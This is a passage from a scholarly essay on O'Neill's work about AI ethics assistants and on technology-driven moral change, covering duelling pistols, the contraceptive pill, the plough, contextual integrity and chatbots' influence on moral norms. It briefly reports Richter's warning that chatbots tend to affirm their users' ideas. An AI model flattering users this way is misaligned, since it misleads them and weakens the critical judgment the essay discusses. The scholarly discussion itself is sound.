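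The argument is weakest where it infers from a system's opacity that its user will lack reasons. When Flora asks why the assistant recommended the chicken, she could be asking what caused the output or what justifies the action. O'Neill and colleagues say the assistant could naturally start by sharing what prompted its advice, but they doubt this would work because the factors inside such systems don't translate easily into human concepts. But Flora mainly needs the justification. If the assistant points out that her grandmother spent the afternoon cooking and would take a refusal as a rejection, Flora can judge whether this is true and whether it matters. Similarly, we can check a mathematician's proof without knowing in any detail how the mathematician's brain came up with it. O'Neill and colleagues accept that a user who acquired adequate reasons in this way would no longer depend on the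 assistant's word, but in 2022 they thought it remained to be seen whether systems could provide such reasons.

Language models now produce reasons on request, and there is some evidence that people respond to them as reasons. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that offered relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced conspiracy beliefs by a little over half a standard deviation. The results differed sharply when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Conspiracy theories are about facts, so these findings may not carry over to questions about gratitude or the moral status of chickens. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that users of an opaque system have nothing to go on except its authority.

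Opacity also causes another problem. A language model can write a decent case for either eating the chicken or refusing it, and the case Flora reads may have little to do with what produced the recommendation. She would have real reasons, but the selection might be biased, which brings back the problem of outside influence. Asking the model for the opposing case would help.

Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, object that programs offering ethical guidance would work like black boxes, so clinical staff couldn't explain and justify treatment decisions to patients and colleagues. A program that writes out its argument gives staff something to explain, but they would still have to judge the argument themselves before they could honestly present it as their justification.

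### How people rate a chatbot's moral advice

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. They used 20 dilemmas from the column and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. The 187 participants in their pilot study, who included MBA students and a small panel of academics and clergy, didn't know which adviser had written each piece of advice. Participants who rated single pieces of advice found the two sources about equally useful. Those who chose between the two preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

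The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said they would rather hear from an AI than from a human expert in 27.4% of cases. The other two groups read both pieces of advice and said which was more useful. They chose the AI's advice in 46.8% of cases when the sources were labelled and 53.7% when they weren't. The rise from 27.4% may reflect people overcoming a prejudice once they see the advice, or it may reflect the change of question. The labelled and unlabelled groups answered the same question, and the difference between them suggests that knowing the source lowers the AI's share by about seven points.

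These figures measure how useful advice seems to someone reading about a stranger's problem. They don't show that the advice was right, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its substance from how smoothly it reads. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises a similar objection to an earlier study in which people rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of undergraduates. The grandmother problem is about understanding, which Meincke and colleagues didn't measure. An experimenter could test understanding by asking participants to explain the advice once it has been taken away, or to handle a similar case on their own. In four of the dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its advice. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah had given clear directives in those cases, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. If people find directives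 more useful, they may not give the highest ratings to the advice that teaches them most.

### Lost skills, lower standards and the freedom to do wrong

O'Neill and colleagues discuss several other risks more briefly, including moral deskilling, Shannon Vallor's term for losing moral abilities through disuse. If the assistant always reminds Flora to think of the cook's feelings, she may stop thinking of them unprompted. They add that she may be obliged to consider her grandmother spontaneously, in which case even a well-meant reminder would replace something she ought to do herself. They note that whether assistants weaken moral skills is an empirical question, and they want good evidence that this doesn't happen before anyone releases such a technology. That is a demanding standard, and nobody applied it to general-purpose chatbots. They think preparatory assistance is less likely to cause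 deskilling because it aims to leave the user with skills and information she can use later.

An assistant that constantly pointed out Flora's failures might also lead her to lower her standards. O'Neill and colleagues borrow an example from Giubilini and Savulescu, in which a strict utilitarian hears that the theory requires giving half of one's income to charity and starts to find it too demanding. That reaction could be a convenient excuse, but it could also be a sensible reason to reconsider, since people often find out what they think of a principle by seeing what it requires of them.

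The objection about freedom comes from the debate over drugs and genetic interventions, where John Harris and others argued that moral enhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong. It has little force against an assistant that only advises, because Flora can still order the beef. It would matter for a device that permanently changed her moral outlook or bypassed her agency so that she always acted on her values.

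### Where this leaves the Socratic assistant

In the moral enhancement debate, O'Neill and colleagues are more cautious than Savulescu, Giubilini and the other philosophers whose proposals they discuss. They call the three main problems they raise "rather serious obstacles" to the hope that AI can help people improve, though they don't rule it out. Their worry about people acting without adequate reasons also counts against Klincewicz's own earlier plan to take advantage of people's excessive trust in machines.

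Defenders of Socratic assistants share much of this caution. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed theirs as an alternative to biotechnology, which they considered dangerous, and to earlier uses of AI. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could be more effective than human instruction only if it aimed to increase people's capacity to decide reflectively for themselves, rather than to influence their behaviour directly. Such an assistant avoids much of what O'Neill and colleagues object to. It needs less moral data because it can work with what Flora tells it in conversation. It is also supposed to leave her with reasons, and the practice should strengthen her skills rather than replace them.

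An assistant that questions Flora's beliefs doesn't escape outside influence, since someone has to decide which beliefs it questions and what counts as a good answer. Richter warns that chatbots tend to affirm their users' ideas, whereas critical judgment needs the kind of resistance a good friend or teacher provides. Users also have to push back, and Tomaino's participants argued less when they thought they were talking to a machine. But their chatbot was trying to win the argument, and people might argue more with one that asks questions and visibly changes its position when they make a good point.

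## How technology and chatbots may change a society's morality

Flora began to doubt her choice of lunch because her friends were arguing about it. A technology that changed arguments like this for millions of people could change what their society considers right, even if it did each of them little harm. O'Neill has studied how technologies changed moral norms in the past and how to judge whether to welcome such changes.

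Technomoral change is change in moral norms, values or practices in which technology plays a part. A moral revolution is a radical change in the morality of a group, such as the abolition of slavery. Philosophers disagree about what else a revolution requires. Robert Baker emphasizes the role of activists, Kwame Anthony Appiah the speed of the change, and Nigel Pleasants the way it accumulates. O'Neill co-wrote a survey of this literature, *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (2022).

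In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora et al., 2022), O'Neill and eight other philosophers then examined technology's role in moral change. The paper takes no side in the dispute about criteria. It defines a technomoral revolution as any radical change in a society's morally significant practices in which technology plays a noteworthy role. This definition covers changes in what people do even if few of them change their minds. It also does not require separating moral norms from other norms, which O'Neill's earlier work suggests would be difficult.

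### Pistols and the end of the duel

Aristocratic men in early modern Europe often fought duels to defend their honour, for example after an insult or an accusation of theft. The custom had died out in Britain by the middle of the nineteenth century. Appiah argues that this was partly because businessmen and tradesmen took up duelling, after which it no longer did much for a gentleman's honour. Hopster and colleagues add that pistols helped these newcomers take it up.

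For most of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, duellists used swords. Aristocrats generally owned swords and had learned to fence young, unlike most other people, and a small difference in skill could decide the fight. Over the eighteenth century duellists switched to pistols, partly because they thought pistols were fairer. A merchant could get a pistol more easily than a sword and needed less practice to use it. But aristocrats valued duelling because it won them the respect of their peers, which it could do only while it was exclusive. Once aristocrats lost interest, the middle class had less reason to copy them, and the custom no longer had powerful men to protect it. The popular press and its cartoons also made duellists look ridiculous.

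Pistols also made duels less deadly, which might have helped the custom survive. Early pistols often missed, and as they became more accurate, duellists stood further apart and discouraged sights and rifling. Most gentlemen didn't carry pistols and had to fetch them, which gave tempers time to cool and friends time to intervene. A man could also prove his courage by standing under fire and then shooting into the air. If pistols helped to end duelling, they did so by changing who took part.

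The historian Robert Shoemaker, whose research supplies many of these details, rejects the idea that middle-class duellists caused duelling to decline. In his London data, the vast majority of duellists were gentlemen both in 1660–1724 and in 1775–1800. He thinks instead that honour came to require more gentleness and self-control, and that lawsuits and newspaper statements became more attractive ways to defend a reputation. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and note that the proportion of non-gentlemen did rise. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that a small minority was enough to make duelling vulgar. Duelling declined at different times in different countries, so comparing them might help test the explanation. If it is right, duelling should have declined sooner where pistols brought in more outsiders.

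### Pills, meat and ploughs

Hopster and colleagues describe five roles that technology can play in moral change. O'Neill wrote the first draft of that part of the paper, and all nine authors edited it. In the story of the duel, pistols played two of these roles by giving people new options and then destabilizing an entrenched norm.

The contraceptive pill also gave people a new option, sex with little risk of pregnancy. In the early 1970s, 29% of Americans said premarital sex was "not wrong at all", and by the 2010s 55% did. People who want moral change can also use technology to pursue it. The campaigner Margaret Sanger's organization, for example, helped to fund the research behind the pill in the 1950s. Activists can't fully control the results, though. Once the pill had separated sex from reproduction, it became harder to argue that homosexuality was wrong because it couldn't produce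 children, and some scholars think this helped homosexuality become more accepted decades later.

Technology can also change an action's payoffs, meaning the gains and losses in anything a person values, including animal welfare. Suppose a diner believes factory farming is wrong but likes chicken too much to give it up. If a shop starts selling meat grown from cells at the same price and with the same taste, the diner can switch without changing any moral belief. The new option might also change other people's beliefs, because people who see no alternative to a practice often regard it as natural or never ask whether it is wrong. Pleasants argues that wage labour helped the case against slavery by giving people a plausible alternative to point to.

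This may or may not happen with meat. Hopster and colleagues report that concern for animals has grown in the West, while meat production in Europe and North America has risen since the 1960s. Technology has contributed to both trends. Antibiotics and vaccines made mass production possible, and industrial farming hid the animals from the public, but activists have used smartphones and social media to show people what happens on these farms.

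The plough illustrates how long technology's effects can last. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength and is harder to combine with childcare than farming with hoes and digging sticks. In societies that adopted the plough, men mostly did the farming and women mostly worked at home. This division of labour produced more food, so norms that supported it were more likely to persist, and institutions such as dowries then reinforced them. Hopster and colleagues use the term "moral niche" for an environment like this, in which some moral norms are more likely to survive than others.

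The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that societies with a tradition of ploughing still have less equal gender norms, and fewer women in paid work, in parliament and among the owners of firms. The differences are fairly small, but they remain after controls for income, religion, inheritance rules and many other factors. The economists also used the land's suitability for ploughing to help separate cause from correlation. Hopster and colleagues doubt that the plough's effect was a revolution, because nobody knows what gender norms these societies had before they adopted it. They can say only that societies with and without the plough diverged.

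The four cases can't show how often or how much technology changes morality, because Hopster and colleagues chose cases in which technology seemed to matter. They reject the idea that technology determines a society's norms and want empirical research on how strong its effects are. Others have proposed different lists of mechanisms. One by John Danaher and Henrik Sætra, which Hopster and co-authors (2025) discuss, groups the effects by whether technology changes people's options, relationships or perceptions.

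Hopster and colleagues also avoid saying whether any of these changes was moral progress. They expect many readers to see the sexual revolution as progress, but they mention that the pill often left women solely responsible for contraception and has harmful side effects. This restraint makes sense when the aim is to explain a change, because the same mechanism can make norms better or worse. But someone deciding whether to accept a new technology also needs a way to judge the change.

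### Judging a technology by contextual integrity

O'Neill's method of judging starts from Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy. Nissenbaum argued for what she called contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow in ways that fit the norms of its social context, such as a library or a hospital. This explains why it matters whether ten strangers each glance into your shopping cart once or one company records its contents ten times.

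In *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022), O'Neill extended contextual integrity from privacy to all human concerns. In this version, a context has integrity to the extent that its characteristic norms and practices advance the ends its participants share. "Ends" here covers everything a person values.

The evaluator first identifies the entrenched norms that a technology is likely to disrupt, including norms that apply across many contexts. A disruption is only a provisional warning, so the evaluator then considers how the technology would affect individual and shared ends. If the disrupted norm was helping people achieve shared ends, the warning was justified, but if it was hindering them, they may be better off without it. Finally, the evaluator decides whether the change is acceptable overall, and may reject the society's ends or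 appeal to principles the society doesn't accept.

The presumption in favour of old norms comes from Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it there. A norm may have lasted because it does something useful that nobody has noticed.

In an example that isn't O'Neill's, Flora refuses her grandmother's chicken, hurts her feelings and sends her an apology written by a chatbot. This disrupts the norm that people apologize in their own words. Flora benefits because she wants to make up with her grandmother and may be bad at writing. Her grandmother wants a sign that Flora has thought about what happened, and she might get one if Flora read the message carefully and meant it. But if everyone did this, a graceful apology would no longer be a sign of thought, much as a duel stopped being a sign of rank once merchants could fight one. The norm seems to serve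 a shared end, so the warning looks justified.

That doesn't settle the matter, because the old norm favoured articulate people over those who were just as sorry but couldn't express it, and a new norm of apologizing face to face might serve everyone better. In the last step, an evaluator could also object that Flora is passing off someone else's words as her own, whatever the effects. The procedure directs attention to what apologies are for, though it doesn't calculate an answer. Someone who asked only whether the message pleased the grandmother might miss that purpose.

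### Van de Poel's objections

van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, welcomed the procedure because the literature on technomoral change had mostly described changes without offering a way to judge them. But he argued that it would miss some harms. A coal plant can damage the climate without disrupting any entrenched norm, since many norms date from a time when few people worried about the environment. A digital technology can likewise make powerful people more powerful while everyone follows the existing rules. Social media raise a different problem, because they mix friendship, work and public debate, and people no longer know which context's norms apply.

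Van de Poel also objected to the presumption in favour of old norms. Some norms survive because they suit the powerful, and these can be deeply immoral. With climate change, the greater danger may be changing norms too slowly. He doubted that "ends" was a useful standard, since people's values can be mistaken. He suggested that human capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, might serve better.

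O'Neill replied in *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change* (2023), conceding that some bad technologies don't threaten contextual integrity. An evaluator who found no violation in the coal plant case could still condemn the plant in the last step by arguing that nature has value in itself. On the problem of unequal power, O'Neill pointed out that the evaluator also looks at how the technology affects people's ends and may find that the society's norms already served its shared ends badly. The evaluator can also treat a whole society as a context. Mixing friendship and work on social media may violate that context's integrity if it undermines shared ends, even when neither setting has a clear norm against it.

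The reply shows that the procedure permits the right conclusion about the coal plant, but not that contextual integrity helps anyone reach it. That conclusion depends entirely on the argument about nature, and an evaluator who shared the society's indifference to nature might approve the plant. The answer about power is stronger, because asking whose ends a norm serves can expose an injustice that nobody in the society regards as a violation.

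O'Neill also described limits to this conservatism. People have always had reasons to look for improvements, such as the many deaths of women in childbirth. How cautious people should be about changing a norm depends on how old it is and how well they understand what it does. An old norm has had time to become useful in ways that are hard to see, and its society has had time to deal with its bad effects. But if people understand its role well, they can change it with more confidence. In response to van de Poel, O'Neill added that the more the environment has changed, the weaker the initial case for keeping old norms.

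The approach can favour a new technology over even a very old practice. O'Neill imagines an evaluator who concludes that artificial wombs would disrupt many norms about motherhood but advance equality and greatly improve the health of parents and infants. The evaluator could favour them because they increase contextual integrity. This answers the charge that the approach defends tradition for its own sake. The new rule about changed environments also suits climate change well. O'Neill's reply doesn't discuss capabilities, and it leaves the evaluator's ends as the final standard, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice if those ends are bad.

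Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, questions whether the method can handle very disruptive technologies at all, though he is mainly concerned with Nissenbaum's privacy version. When a technology creates a new setting, evaluators have to borrow norms from an older one. Nissenbaum, for example, judged records of web searches by the confidentiality rules of libraries. Prégent argues that this undermines the method, because the reason to trust a context's norms was that they had developed to suit that context. Evaluators also have to choose which norm should prevail, and they will choose according to their own politics and ethics. Prégent concludes that the method can assess such technologies only in retrospect.

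O'Neill's version is less vulnerable to the first objection because O'Neill considers people's ends as well as their norms, and ends such as health and friendship can carry over into a new setting. It is just as vulnerable to the second objection, although O'Neill is open about the evaluator's role.

### Computers that praise and blame

Chatbots are a good test of these ideas because there were no settled norms for talking to a machine about right and wrong. O'Neill's project *When Computers Join the Moral Conversation* ran from September 2023 to August 2024. According to Eindhoven University of Technology, the project aimed to identify the conversational roles that most urgently needed ethical scrutiny and to develop initial recommendations. O'Neill also used the title for a four-page essay (2023) in an anthology from AI100, a long-running study of AI and its effects on society.

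According to the grant description, unless someone acts, people will routinely meet computers that "appear to praise and blame", command, scold and express moral emotions, and this could profoundly influence human values and norms. The word "appear" leaves open whether a computer can really blame anyone. The prediction doesn't depend on the answer, because a computer's scolding can make people feel guilty even if the computer can't really blame them.

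The mechanisms from the history of technology suggest how chatbots might influence morality, although none of the four historical cases involves AI. People keep to norms partly because breaking them has consequences. If Flora is rude to a friend, the friend's anger puts the friendship at risk, which gives Flora a reason to apologize. A chatbot's disapproval has almost no consequences for her, since she can close the window or describe the quarrel again in a more flattering way. Its approval is also easy to get, particularly if Richter is right that chatbots tend to affirm their users' ideas. She could collect plenty of support before speaking to the friend, and might then be less willing to admit that she was wrong.

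Easy access to chatbots could also do a lot of good. A gay teenager in a strict religious town may have nobody safe to ask whether being gay is wrong, but he could ask a chatbot in private. If many teenagers did this, the town's norm against homosexuality might weaken. Some people would call that progress, while others would call it corruption.

A company that changes how its chatbot talks about eating meat could affect millions of conversations on the same day, far more than a friend who scolds people for eating it. A child who grew up with such a chatbot might regard its standards as ordinary good manners. This could create a moral niche like the one around the plough, but the chatbot's effects may be less stable, because companies can change a chatbot much faster than farmers could change their way of farming.

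Applying contextual integrity here soon runs into Prégent's first objection, because a chatbot that comments on Flora's quarrel resembles a friend, a teacher, an advice columnist and a reference book, which all have different norms. People accept a scolding from a friend who knows them well but would find one strange in an encyclopedia. O'Neill's approach at least suggests asking what praise and blame are for. If blame is for repairing a relationship, a chatbot outside the relationship seems badly placed to blame Flora, but it could still help her see why her friend was angry.

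### When everyone has an ethics assistant

O'Neill and colleagues had already raised some of these worries in the handbook chapter. They warned that widespread use of ethics assistants could make people's moral views more alike, which might limit a society's moral progress. They thought polarization and radicalization might be the greater worry with personalized assistants, but they didn't rule out uniformity if the assistants influenced everyone in similar ways.

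Both could happen to Flora's friends. If each of them asked an assistant fitted to their own values, they might all find better arguments for the views they already held. If they all asked the same general-purpose chatbot, its leanings could make their views more alike. They might also disagree more about meat while thinking about it in the same terms, because the chatbots had given everyone the same few considerations.

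Few people regret that most now agree slavery is wrong, but agreement becomes a problem when the shared view is mistaken and nobody is left to challenge it. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that an assistant could make its users change less than they would without it, and that some inconsistency in people's moral beliefs may be useful because it keeps their thinking flexible and creative. An assistant that made everyone's beliefs consistent might remove the doubts that lead people to question a norm.

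The other concern in the chapter is that people would discuss morality with one another less. Some philosophers think that reaching moral agreement through conversation is valuable in itself, and groups often depend on shared norms to hold together. If Flora and her friends had each consulted a phone, they might all have ordered a lunch that fitted their values better, but she wouldn't have heard what the others thought, and they wouldn't have had to answer her. Persuasion experiments that track individual attitudes, like the eight-week study of covert persuasion, would not detect this loss. Researchers would have to measure how often people discuss moral questions with each other and whether those discussions still change their minds.

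Assistants could also make the remaining conversations riskier. O'Neill and colleagues imagine that detailed records of people's moral views could end friendships, lead employers to impose moral purity tests and drive groups further apart. People who expected this might keep unpopular opinions to themselves, including some that later generations would share.

Margaret Sanger held such opinions in 1921, when she founded the American Birth Control League. An AI assistant that had learned its ethics from the respectable opinion of the time might have tried to talk her out of it. One that worked from each user's own values could have helped her plan her campaign and helped her opponents plan theirs.
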